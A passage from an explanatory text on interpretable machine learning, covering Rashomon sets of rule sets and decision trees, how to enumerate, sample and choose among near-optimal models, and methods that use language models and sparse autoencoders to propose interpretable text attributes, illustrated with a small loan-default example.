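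A more serious limit is that models can satisfy the penalty without differing in any useful way. Suppose two attributes never vary in the training data. Two models can both rely on missed payments, with a slope of 1, while one has a slope of 100 on the first constant attribute and the other has a slope of 100 on the second. Their gradients, (1, 100, 0) and (1, 0, 100), are almost at right angles, but the models give the same output for every training case. Similarly, two image networks can use alternate pixels to detect the same object. Ross and colleagues suggest first compressing the images into a few underlying factors, as they did for the images of shapes.

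In these experiments, they also knew how many functions to look for, and every function could fit the labels perfectly. Real data rarely offer either advantage. Despite the word "rules" in the paper's title, the models are neural networks. The penalty doesn't apply directly to if-then rules, which have no useful gradient because their output stays constant until a condition flips. One could distil a rule set from each network, but each rule set would need to be tested for faithfulness to its network, like any surrogate.

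### Listing every rule set that is good enough

With rule sets one can work directly on the list of possible answers. The Rashomon set takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, start from a list of candidate rules and give each rule set S the score

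f(S) = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The Rashomon set contains every rule set with f(S) ≤ θ, where the user chooses θ. Only the number of rules counts here, so the rule "C and D" is penalized no more than the rule "A".

For the loan table, let the candidates be "A", "B" and "C and D", with λ = 1/24 and θ = 1/8 (3/24). Each mistake adds 1/12 to the score, as much as two rules add.

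| Rule set | Mistakes | Rules | Score | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 6 | 0 | 12/24 | no |
| A | 1 | 1 | 3/24 | **yes** |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5/24 | no |
| C and D | 4 | 1 | 9/24 | no |
| A, or B | 1 | 2 | 4/24 | no |
| A, or C and D | 0 | 2 | 2/24 | **yes** |
| B, or C and D | 0 | 2 | 2/24 | **yes** |
| A, or B, or C and D | 0 | 3 | 3/24 | **yes** |

Four of the eight rule sets qualify. The shortest, "A", is exactly at the threshold, so a slightly stricter θ would exclude it. The longest also qualifies, although its "B" covers nobody whom "A" misses.

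Three candidates allow only eight rule sets, but 30 candidates allow more than a billion. Ciaperoni and colleagues avoid checking most of them with a method called branch and bound, which starts from the empty set and adds rules one at a time. It relies on the fact that adding a rule can repair a missed positive but can never undo a false alarm. The score of any extension of S is therefore at least

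b(S) = share of cases wrongly predicted positive + λ × number of rules in S.

This leads to three ways to stop early:

- If b(S) is above θ, the program drops S and everything that extends it.
- If b(S) + λ is above θ, S itself may qualify, but no extension can.
- Otherwise there is room for at most (θ − b(S))/λ further rules.

Suppose "C" is a fourth candidate for the loan table and comes first in the list. It covers two repayers, so b is 4/24 + 1/24 = 5/24, which is already above 3/24. The program can drop all eight rule sets that contain "C" after this one check. (The printed version of the third bound compares the remaining room with the number of rules already in S, which would wrongly discard "A, or C and D" here. The program presumably does it correctly, since its counts match those of an exact solver.)

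With 30 candidates on a dataset about poisonous and edible mushrooms, the program found all 15 qualifying rule sets in 0.006 seconds, while a version without the bounds took more than eight hours. But the number of qualifying sets grows exponentially with θ, and the bounds can't help when the program has to output a hundred million of them. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that existing methods for rule-based models also scale poorly with the number of candidate rules and the maximum number of rules.

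### Drawing a fair sample

When the list is too long, Ciaperoni and colleagues sample from it. They divide the rule sets into random cells, because a random search would favour the rule sets that are easiest to reach. For each division, the program forms a test group by flipping a coin for each candidate rule. Rule sets with an even number of rules from the test group go into one cell, and those with an odd number go into the other. Each further test group splits the cells again, so k groups produce 2^k cells. The program then lists the qualifying rule sets in one random cell and picks one of them at random.

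The program also uses these cells to estimate how many rule sets qualify. It counts the qualifying sets in one cell and multiplies by the number of cells. Four sets qualify for the loan table. If the test group is "A" and "C and D", two of them have an even number of rules from the group and two have an odd number, so either cell gives the right estimate, 2 × 2 = 4. If the test group contains only "A", the odd cell has three sets and the even cell has one, so the estimate is 6 or 2. The program therefore repeats the count with new groups and takes the median estimate.

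In theory, this gives every qualifying rule set a nearly equal chance of being drawn, and the user can set how accurate the count must be. For the experiments, Ciaperoni and colleagues chose settings that guarantee only a 10% chance that the count is within 20% of the true number. The actual counts were much more accurate. On a credit dataset, for example, the program estimated 2,810 rule sets when the true number was 2,807.

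A sample is enough to learn what is typical of the Rashomon set. Ciaperoni and colleagues could closely estimate the range of each attribute's importance from 400 of 2,003 rule sets. Samples of about 140 from another 1,409 also showed how differently most of the rule sets treated men and women, but they were less reliable for estimating the smallest difference. Someone looking for the fairest rule set may therefore not find it in a small sample.

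Giving every qualifying rule set an equal chance of being picked also doesn't make the sample varied. If 990 of 1,000 qualifying rule sets are small variations on "missed a payment" and ten rely on debt, a sample of five will probably contain only the first kind.

### Are they really equally good?

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Rashomon set for the COMPAS data, where the task is to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. The accuracies, which they describe as similar, range from 0.56 to 0.65, a difference of nearly 600 mistakes in a dataset of 6,489 people. The weakest rule sets are hardly better than predicting "no" for everybody, which would be right about 55% of the time because the dataset has 1.232 people who didn't reoffend for each one who did.

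The paper's main point is that rule sets of similar accuracy can differ greatly in fairness. But a rule set that predicts "no" for nearly everybody treats all groups almost alike, so part of the apparent choice between fair and unfair rule sets could be a choice between rule sets that rarely predict "yes" and ones that do so more often.

The problem is that θ is a fixed number, which the user can set anywhere. In some speed tests on the COMPAS data, θ was 0.5 or more, and by the paper's formula even an empty rule set would score 0.45 and qualify. Many other researchers instead set the threshold as a margin from the best score, which at least ties it to what the data allow. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for a choice of rule sets, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be.

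### Trees, and datasets with only one answer

Researchers have taken this approach furthest with decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), for example, presents an exact method for listing them. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that the time and memory exact methods need grow exponentially with tree depth and the number of attributes. Twenty yes/no attributes allow more than 8 × 10^18 trees of depth four.

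Their own method, PRAXIS, saves time by estimating how good a tree can get. A tree's score is, as usual, its number of mistakes plus a penalty for each endpoint. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the program considers starting with the test "missed a payment?", which splits the applicants into two groups. A fast method builds a decent tree for each group, with scores of 4 and 3. The total, 7, is below 10, so the program keeps the test. It then looks for all trees for the first group that score at most 10 − 3 = 7, and all trees for the second group that score at most 10 − 4 = 6. If it finds a tree for the second group that scores 2 instead of 3, it raises the first group's limit to 8 and searches again.

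If the trees from the fast method add up to more than 10, PRAXIS drops the test. A slower method might have found better trees, so PRAXIS can drop a test by mistake and leave the final list incomplete. In the experiments, the list usually contained almost all the trees that exact methods found, and PRAXIS was orders of magnitude faster.

A long list of trees can contain few distinct explanations, because two trees can apply the same conditions in a different order and sort every case identically. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that a Rashomon set can contain many trees that differ in structure but give the same predictions for every test case.

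There may also be no rival rule sets. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) studies trees meant for finding high-risk cases quickly, such as intensive-care patients who are likely to die. Whenever a test sends one group to an endpoint and the other to more tests, the first group's risk must be at least as high as that of any endpoint further down. A doctor can therefore identify many of the highest-risk patients after one or two questions.

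The restriction also shortens the search. If a test would create a group with a higher risk than the last endpoint above it, the program can reject the test immediately. The group's risk is an average of the risks at the endpoints below it, so at least one of those risks would also be too high.

Babbar and colleagues counted the near-optimal falling trees for 21 datasets, averaging over five splits of the data. They found about 1,248 for the COMPAS data and 538 for a set of credit records, but only one for each of nine datasets, including *Adult* and the mushrooms. The count also depends on the kind of model. A heart-disease dataset had just one near-optimal falling tree but an average of 23 near-optimal falling rule lists, which are the same kind of model without the branching. The rule lists also made more mistakes, 27% compared with 19%. A small Rashomon set therefore shows only that few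 models of one kind come within a particular margin of the best one.

### Picking a few from many

The 1,248 trees are too many to read, and choosing a handful requires a measure of how much two complete rule sets differ. The measure can compare their predictions or the attributes they use. For attributes, one can again use the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if two rule sets use the same attributes and 1 if they share none.

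The table compares the four qualifying rule sets for the loan data. The third column covers all sixteen possible profiles, including the ten that no past applicant had.

| Pair of rule sets | Different predictions, 12 past applicants | Different predictions, 16 profiles | Distance by attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" and "A, or C and D" | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| "A" and "B, or C and D" | 1 | 8 | 1.00 |
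| "A" and "A, or B, or C and D" | 1 | 5 | 0.75 |
| "A, or C and D" and "B, or C and D" | 0 | 6 | 0.50 |
| "A, or C and D" and "A, or B, or C and D" | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| "B, or C and D" and "A, or B, or C and D" | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |

Predictions for past applicants are nearly useless for telling apart the rule sets in a Rashomon set, because every rule set has to get most of the labels right, so they can't disagree much on the labelled cases. For example, "A, or C and D" and "B, or C and D" agree on all twelve people, but they disagree about a new applicant who has missed a payment and meets none of the other conditions.

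This can be a problem for methods that remove duplicates. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025) groups trees by their pattern of predictions and keeps one from each group, which works well for removing trees that merely reorder the same tests. But grouping by predictions on the twelve past applicants would put three of the four qualifying rule sets in the same group. The program would keep one of them and could easily discard the only rule set that uses debt but not missed payments.

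It is better to compare the rule sets' predictions on cases without labels. A lender often has plenty of these, such as recent applicants whose loans aren't due yet. Invented profiles also work, but many may not match any real person, and two rule sets that differ only on such profiles are not useful alternatives.

Comparing attributes needs no further cases, and it is closer to what a reader would notice. In a related approach, Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, call two models redundant if a method for measuring importance assigns the same values to every attribute in both. Comparing plain lists of attributes is cruder, because it treats "A and B" and "A, or B" as identical, although they give different predictions for anyone who meets just one of the conditions. It also treats "debt in euros" and "debt in dollars" as completely different,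 much as the penalty counted the networks that divided up the pixels as different.

A reasonable procedure uses both measures. It first removes any rule set that contains an unnecessary rule, which eliminates "A, or B, or C and D". It then starts with one of the best-scoring sets and repeatedly adds the set furthest from those already chosen, provided that it also gives different predictions for some realistic cases. With the attribute distance, starting from "B, or C and D" leads to "A" next. The reader then sees two short rule sets with no attribute in common and can judge which makes more sense.

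### How to decide between rivals

The most convincing way to choose is to find new cases on which the rivals disagree and wait for the outcomes. A standard method for finding such cases treats the near-optimal models as a committee and measures how evenly they vote. If a share s of them predicts default, the disagreement is

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when the vote is tied. For an applicant who has only missed a payment, three of the four qualifying rule sets predict default, so the disagreement is 0.81. For an applicant who only has high debt, the vote is two against two and the disagreement is 1. The lender would therefore learn more from the applicant with high debt. If she repays, that counts against the two rule sets that contain "B".

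The result depends on which rule sets are on the committee. Without "A, or B, or C and D", the vote would be two against one in both cases. This is why Nguyen and colleagues remove duplicates before voting. They also object to the usual committee, a random forest, because many of its trees are poor and their disagreements may reflect only their own errors. On five standard datasets, choosing new cases to label with their method improved accuracy by up to 20% over standard approaches. They measured how well the models predicted after more cases were labeled, but did not test whether anyone ended up with the right explanation.

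A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by granting the loan, but at least one good rule set predicts that each informative applicant will default. A single outcome is also weak evidence, because some people default for reasons that no attribute records. If missed payments and high debt nearly always go together, few applicants will have one without the other. The choice between rule sets then hardly affects the lender's accuracy, but it still matters to an applicant who wants to know whether paying off her debt would help.

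Experts can use what they already know immediately. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets an expert correct an image classifier by asking for a different model. The classifier compares parts of a picture with stored examples, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities. An expert in identifying skin cancer might notice that one prototype shows something irrelevant and ask for a model that doesn't use it.

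The tool can answer in seconds because it keeps the image-processing part of the network fixed and varies only the final weights. The weights of all nearly optimal models then form approximately an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each prototype. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the weights to a flat surface. Any point where this surface crosses the ellipsoid is a good model without that prototype. If the surface misses the ellipsoid, the tool reports that no such model exists among those it considers. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, so the removal also changed how the model used the remaining prototypes.

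A credit officer could do the same with the loan table. If she rejects debt because applicants report it unreliably, "A" and "A, or C and D" remain. If she rejects the age of the account, only "A" remains. If she also insists that the rules classify all twelve past applicants correctly, no rule set remains, and she knows exactly which of her demands conflict. But her knowledge can be wrong too. A physician who removed asthma from the pneumonia model because "asthma can't lower the risk" would be right about medicine but could worsen the model's predictions for ordinary hospital patients.

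Outcomes don't help determine what an existing model relies on. If researchers can run the model on altered cases, they can use the tests for surrogates here too. With a neural network, they can also identify the internal units that most affect the output and check which inputs activate them. If these units respond to missed payments and none responds to debt, "A" is the better explanation, even if "B" matches every output on record.

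Looking inside the network also has a weakness, because people usually work out what a unit stands for from the inputs that activate it. If everyone with high debt in those inputs has also missed a payment, a unit for debt looks the same as a unit for missed payments. Inputs from elsewhere can separate the two. Tracing how the unit interacts with the rest of the network can too, but it is difficult.

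### Choosing the convenient answer

One objection is that whoever chooses between good models can choose for self-serving reasons. Heile and colleagues mention as an advantage that once a program has listed the Rashomon set, a simple loop through the list finds the best model for any secondary goal. That goal could be fairness, but it could also be to avoid mentioning an attribute that would embarrass the company. Fairwashing worked this way, by listing many candidate explanations and keeping the one that looked best.

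The fairwashed rule lists misdescribed a random forest that kept making the decisions, whereas a lender that picks "B, or C and D" from the Rashomon set and then uses it gives applicants a true account of how it decides. Claiming that the data required this choice may still be misleading, because the applicant who has only missed a payment gets a loan under this rule set but not under "A, or C and D", and the records give no reason to prefer either decision. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this kind of arbitrariness in predictions of reoffending, where a defendant's freedom can depend on it.

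A company could do the same without a list by training models until one suits it. The list makes this easier, but it also gives outsiders a way to challenge the company's choice. If a lender claims it has to use a certain attribute to predict defaults accurately, a regulator who can search the Rashomon set can check whether an equally accurate rule set omits that attribute. Some researchers search Rashomon sets for less discriminatory models.

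To make such claims easier to check, Ciaperoni and colleagues scramble one attribute's values and divide the rule set's new score by its old one. A ratio of 1 means the attribute makes no difference. They then report the lowest and highest ratios across the whole Rashomon set. In the loan example, swapping the values of A between the defaulters and the repayers gives ratios from 1, for "B, or C and D", to 10, for "A, or C and D". A lender using the second rule set could truthfully say that it depends heavily on missed payments, but not that every good rule set does.

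With θ at 1/8, the lowest ratio is 1 for all four attributes, so none is indispensable. With θ at 1/12, only the two perfect rule sets qualify, and both depend on C and D. The choice of threshold can therefore affect which attributes look necessary, and so can the choice of model class. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) found that the importance of attributes can vary substantially between model classes.

Publishing the candidate rules, the threshold and the number of qualifying rule sets would let others repeat the search. Setting the selection criteria before anyone sees the list would also help. The rule set that looks fairest out of 1,409 will look that way partly by chance in those records, so it needs to be tested on new cases. Ciaperoni and colleagues used separate data to test the accuracy of the rule sets they chose for fairness, but a company that wants a convenient answer has little reason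 to look for evidence against it.

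## Letting a language model write the attributes

All the methods so far start from a table with columns such as "missed a payment". If the lender had only a letter from each applicant, a rule learner would have no columns to search. Speeches, photographs and long transcripts pose the same problem. A program can count words, but a rule such as "if the letter contains 'unfortunately', predict default" doesn't make clear what the word has to do with repaying a loan.

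A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language, can supply the missing columns. It reads some letters from each class and proposes attributes in plain words, such as "blames a late payment on somebody else". It then marks whether each letter has each attribute. The marks form a yes/no table, and an ordinary statistical method can identify which attributes predict the outcome.

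Splitting the work this way is practical because a language model can take in only a few labelled examples at a time, as Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, so it can't compare thousands of letters at once. Marking a single letter is easier, and anyone who doubts a mark can check it against the letter.

### Revising the list after each round

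*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) repeats these steps and uses the mistakes from each round to improve the list of attributes, which it calls a rubric. One language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both writes the rubric and marks the cases.

1. The language model receives the names of the classes and some labelled examples, and writes ten yes/no attributes.
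2. For each training case, it receives the text and the rubric, and returns ten zeros and ones.
3. A logistic regression learns a weight for each attribute. The program estimates its accuracy by repeatedly training on four fifths of the training cases and testing on the rest.
4. The program calculates how often each attribute occurs in each class, and how much accuracy changes without it.
5. The language model receives these figures, some misclassified cases and any recently rejected rubrics. It keeps the attributes with the largest weights and replaces those that made no difference.
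6. If the new rubric has a higher estimated accuracy, it becomes the current one. Otherwise it joins the rejected rubrics.

One task was to recognise emotions in online comments. The first rubric included "presence of exclamation marks", which are common in comments expressing several emotions. A later rubric replaced this with the presence of a concrete threat, which points to anger. The table gives the accuracy on test cases after 15 rounds.

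| Task | Word counts | First rubric | Final rubric | Language model answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion (7 classes) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The extra rounds didn't help with news, where a class name like "sports" already makes it clear what to look for. On the credit task, the language model on its own labeled about 80% of applicants risky when only half were, and it did no better than chance.

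The gains are uncertain because each test set had only 100 cases. At 69% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, more than the 3.7 points gained on the credit task. Butler and colleagues averaged over three splits of the data, but if the splits redivide the same 500 cases, some test cases also guided the search.

The credit result is also weak evidence for this approach in particular. The original data were a table that the team converted to text, and the final rubric consists of thresholds like "net fraction of revolving burden above 40". A rule learner could have found these in the original columns, but the comparison didn't include one.

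The final model is also a weighted sum, not a rule set. Logistic regression adds up the weights of the attributes that are present and converts the total into a probability. In the credit model, high revolving debt has a weight of 0.65, so it multiplies the odds of being "at risk" by e^0.65, or about 1.9. Having few satisfactory accounts (0.54) and a recent illegal trade (0.51) together raise the odds more. Butler and colleagues suggest explaining a decision as "at risk because of high revolving debt and past delinquency". Another applicant with the same two attributes could be classed as safe if the rest of her record was good, so this explanation is not a rule, although it sounds like one.

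The methods in this section produce only weighted sums or lists of separate attributes. The marks have the same form as the loan table, so any of the rule learners described earlier could learn a rule set from them.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, use a similar loop on the long transcripts that AI models produce while working on a problem. The language model compares two models' transcripts for the same question and proposes differences, which a logistic regression uses to tell the two models apart. The regression was 80% to 93% accurate for the smallest and largest models of one family. One attribute from another comparison was writing Python code to solve mathematics problems. A model trained for programming did this on 20% of the questions. A general model dealt with code on only 2%, where it just read diagram code included in the question. They also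 tried having the language model write the decision rules itself, which is closer to a rule set, but this was much less accurate. The language model has to read a whole batch of transcripts at once, and only a few fit.

### Finding the pattern before describing it

In these loops, the language model proposes attributes that might matter after seeing only a few examples. HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, instead finds predictive patterns in all the texts first and describes them afterwards. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units out of many. The input is an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that another model produces to summarise a text. For each text, only the k units with the highest values stay active, and training minimises the squared difference between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. Each text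 expresses only a few concepts, so a unit often comes to respond to just one concept, such as food safety.

The labels play no part in this training. They come in at the next step, where a lasso regression picks the units that predict the outcome by minimising

average squared error + λ × sum of the absolute weights.

As in RuleFit, the penalty sets most weights to zero. A language model then reads texts that strongly activate a chosen unit, along with texts that don't, and describes the difference. For example, headlines that mention surprise tended to attract more engagement, and those that ask the reader a direct question tended to attract less.

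The description may not match the unit. A unit that responds to unpaid mortgages could get the description "mentions money", which also fits many other letters. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power can be lost this way. They measure predictive power by the gap in average outcome between texts with and without an attribute, where outcomes range from 0 to 1. The gap for the description differs from the gap for the unit by at most

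The ratio's numerator is 1 minus the lower of precision and recall. Its denominator is the share of texts without the attribute or the share in which the unit is not active, whichever is lower.

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the unit, and recall is the share of texts activating the unit that fit the description. Suppose a unit is active for 8% of letters and has a gap of 0.30. A description with 90% recall and 80% precision fits 9% of letters, so the limit is 0.20/0.91, or about 0.22, and the description's gap is at least 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. With the same recall but 25% precision, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and one can instead mark new texts and measure the description's own gap.

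In tests on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the method's 60 descriptions were significantly related to the outcome, compared with at most 24 for any other method. On synthetic data with known answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than theirs. It also cost less than a tenth as much as recent methods that rely on language models throughout, because it doesn't need a language model to mark every text for every candidate.

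An autoencoder can also find attributes that nobody would think to propose. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B's responses contained garbled characters more often than a Qwen model's. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are suited to discovering unknown concepts, even if they do worse on tasks where the concept is known in advance.

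### Holding other differences fixed

An attribute can predict the label on new texts and still be misleading. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Harini and colleagues (2026) ran HypotheSAEs on speeches in Congress and found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker. But mainly the majority party uses this phrase, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the relationship reversed. Testing on held-out speeches wouldn't reveal this, because most of them also come from sessions with a Republican majority.

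*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) lets a researcher name such circumstances, called covariates, in advance. The method then looks for differences that hold within each group. It keeps the autoencoder and changes only how the lasso selects units.

In an invented example, a lender has 100 letters from applicants at a city branch, 80 of whom defaulted, and 100 from applicants at a country branch, 20 of whom defaulted. Fifty city letters mention the bus, and 40 of those applicants defaulted. No country letters mention it. Across both branches, the default rate is 80% among letters that mention the bus and 40% among the rest, so mentioning the bus seems to predict default. But among city letters alone, the rate is 80% whether or not they mention the bus.

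Xu and colleagues remove such differences by subtracting each group's average from both the attribute and the outcome, a step called demeaning. A city defaulter's outcome becomes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a city repayer's becomes −0.8. For the 50 letters that mention the bus, the outcomes add up to 40 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8 = 0, so the attribute no longer predicts default. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups, since large groups would otherwise dominate the selection.

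Demeaning fails if an attribute signals default in one branch and repayment in the other, because the two effects cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues let the regression learn a separate adjustment to the attribute's weight for each covariate. If an attribute has a weight of −1 and an adjustment of +2 for the city, its effect is −1 in the country and +1 in the city. The method selects an attribute if either its weight or its adjustment is large. But even one covariate roughly doubles the number of weights, and a rare covariate leaves little data for estimating its adjustments.

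The team tested both versions on pairs of text collections that they built from bill summaries, so they knew which topics differed. A language model then scored each description from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched a true difference.

| Method | Relevant topics are rare | Difference reverses over time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Separate adjustments | 0.36 | 0.60 |
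| Language model told the covariates | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Each version worked in the situation it was meant for and failed in the other, so a researcher has to know which situation applies. Telling a language model about the covariates was no substitute for the statistics. However, the test with rare topics was favourable because the covariates identified exactly the topics whose differences counted as correct.

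On real data, experts rated the attributes from the demeaning method somewhat more helpful than those from the ordinary lasso, with an average of 3.10 out of 5 compared with 2.50. These averages cover only the attributes that one method found and the other didn't. Each method had five such attributes, and two experts rated each one, so the difference could easily be chance.

The method also can't discover which covariates matter. Sengupta and colleagues leave this to language models. In their system, ExperiGen, one model proposes a hypothesis, another chooses covariates and runs a statistical test, and the first revises the hypothesis based on the result. This is how they found the problem with "unanimous consent". The system adjusts its significance level for how many times an idea is revised, but not for how many ideas it starts with. Chance findings can therefore accumulate, so a separate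 test on held-out data is important.

A company also tested one of ExperiGen's hypotheses, that centred web forms with a soft shadow get more sign-ups. It sent half of its visitors at random to a page with such a form, which got about 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old page. Random assignment rules out differences between the visitors as the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the position or the shadow increased sign-ups.

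### Avoiding the same attribute in different words

A language model can easily propose near-duplicates, such as "mentions money trouble" and "describes financial difficulties". A list of ten attributes may then contain only three or four distinct ideas, so each method needs a way to avoid this repetition.

Butler and colleagues test attributes by removing one at a time. If two attributes are near-duplicates, removing either one makes little difference, so both look unnecessary and the language model may replace them both. Their regression also has a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which favors keeping both duplicates. If two identical attributes need a total weight of 1, that sum is 1 when one attribute has all the weight and 0.5 when they share it equally, so the regression keeps both. The lasso uses the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in either case, so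 if one attribute is slightly more accurate, the lasso tends to keep only that one. Butler and colleagues suggest this kind of selection for future work.

HypotheSAEs limits redundancy with the lasso and, to some extent, with the autoencoder, which can rebuild a text from a few units only if they carry different information. But two distinct units can still get similar descriptions. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, two of the attributes that distinguish Grok-4 from GPT-5 are a polite offer of further help and a polite request for more details, which probably often occur together. The method of Xu and colleagues inherits these strengths and weaknesses, though it lists a unit only once even if both its main weight and its adjustment are large.

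Chen, Mao and colleagues add attributes only when the current list misclassifies a transcript, which discourages additions that repeat the list. Sengupta and colleagues tell the language model to propose something new. When the list gets too long, they keep the hypotheses whose wordings differ most from one another. Without the instruction to propose something new, the system kept returning to two or three obvious patterns, and the number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 10 on headlines and from 16 to 9 on fake reviews.

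Two attributes can sound unrelated but still apply to nearly the same texts, as "names the hotel in full" and "mentions the city" might in reviews. Since the marks show which texts have each attribute, one could measure this overlap with the Jaccard distance that Zhang and Gionis use for rules.

### Why "Chicago" predicts fake reviews

A description can sound convincing without being true of the data. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies this with 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them written by people paid to invent them. In a simple classifier based on word counts, "Chicago", "husband" and "luxury" were signs of a fake review. Qu, Guo and Wang gave a language model 30 predictive words and asked what they might have in common. For "Chicago", it generated the hypothesis that fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names.

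To check whether such descriptions were more than plausible, Qu and colleagues had four language models classify the reviews with and without them. All four did better with the descriptions, by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points. For one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, they also compared descriptions from different sources.

| Source of the descriptions | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 0.59 |
| The model's prior knowledge | 59.9% | 0.57 |
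| Sixty sample reviews | 62.7% | 0.56 |
| Predictive words | 69.6% | 0.66 |

Descriptions based on prior knowledge or sample reviews made the model less accurate than no descriptions at all. Only the descriptions based on predictive words helped. The words came from a classifier that had used all the reviews, so they contained information that the language model couldn't get from sixty examples.

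Even the best descriptions captured only part of the pattern, since the word-count classifier had an F1 score of 0.88 on the same reviews. The descriptions may transfer better to other cities, because someone inventing a review of a Houston hotel would mention Houston, not Chicago. Classifiers trained on the Chicago reviews and tested on hotels in three other cities got 74.0% right with word counts alone, 71.7% with descriptions alone, and 77.9% with both, so the descriptions helped but couldn't replace the word counts.

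Qu and colleagues tested the descriptions as a group, so the results don't show that the explanation for "Chicago" is correct. They also note that a description can match the data without being faithful to the classifier, which used only words.

### When the marks are wrong

The approach depends on a language model's marks, some of which will be wrong. Sengupta and colleagues compared such marks with the majority vote of three experts on 1,000 online posts, using ten attributes such as whether a post contains a metaphor. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.80, while a cheaper method that marked posts by their embeddings scored 0.56.

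An F1 score of 0.80 can correspond to different error rates, depending on how common the attribute is. If precision and recall are both 80%, an attribute present in half the posts is marked wrongly on 20% of all posts, while one present in a tenth of the posts is marked wrongly on 4%. The experts also disagreed with one another fairly often, so some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

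When Sengupta and colleagues reversed 10% of the marks at random, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on headlines and 2.7 on fake reviews. Reversing 20% lowered it by 4.0 and 5.5 points. The number of significant hypotheses fell faster, from 18 to 12 on headlines and from 16 to 10 on fake reviews. This is expected because reversing a share e of the marks multiplies the gap between the classes by 1 − 2e. In the loan table, five of the six defaulters and none of the repayers had missed a payment, a gap of 83 points. With 10% of the marks reversed, the gap would shrink to an average of 67 points.

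A rule with more conditions is more likely to fail because of a wrong mark. If each mark is independently right 90% of the time, someone who meets both conditions in "C and D" is marked correctly on both only 81% of the time, and with three conditions this falls to 73%. A weighted sum may be better when the marks are unreliable, because the other marks can partly make up for a wrong one.

Random errors mostly hide real patterns, but systematic errors can create false ones. A language model may be more likely to mark a review as "vague" if other features of the text suggest that it is fake. "Vague" will then seem to predict fakes even if people would find the genuine reviews equally vague. Hiding the labels doesn't prevent this, because those features are still in the text. Butler and colleagues recommend testing the marks separately from the final accuracy. To detect this bias, the test should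 compare the error rates in the two classes, because an overall F1 score could hide a difference between them.

### What the language model already assumes

The language model's prior assumptions can also affect which attributes it proposes. If asked why borrowers default, it may repeat what people usually write about default. Chen, Mao and colleagues guarded against this by giving the AI models they compared neutral code names such as "Omelet", since a real name can reveal a model's size or speciality. They also ran their method from five random starting points and got similar lists of attributes, but all five runs used the same language model, so they could all miss the same attributes.

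Testing on labelled data can remove a popular but wrong attribute, but it can't add one that the language model never proposed. This is the main argument for finding the patterns first, as HypotheSAEs does. Prior assumptions can still influence how the language model words a pattern, but not which patterns the lasso selects.

A list can also be incomplete because the search stops too soon. Chen, Mao and colleagues point out that if two models differ in several ways, any few of the differences may be enough to tell them apart, and their method stops once it has found enough. If the loan applicants were described in letters instead of a table, a language model could propose missed payments, new accounts and irregular income, classify all twelve applicants correctly, and stop without proposing debt. One could look for an alternative explanation by running the loop again and forbidding the attributes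 already used.

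## How much accuracy a simple rule set gives up

In the loan example, going from "A" to "B, or C and D" adds two conditions and corrects one case out of twelve. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy short rule sets lose on real data. Rudin argues that when the data are a table with meaningful attributes, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. But in benchmarks from 2026, the strongest ensembles are still several percentage points more accurate than the best rule learners. These ensembles are random forests, which average many trees grown independently, and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Much of the disagreement is about which datasets to consider and how long a rule set can be and still count as simple.

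### Drawing and reading the curve

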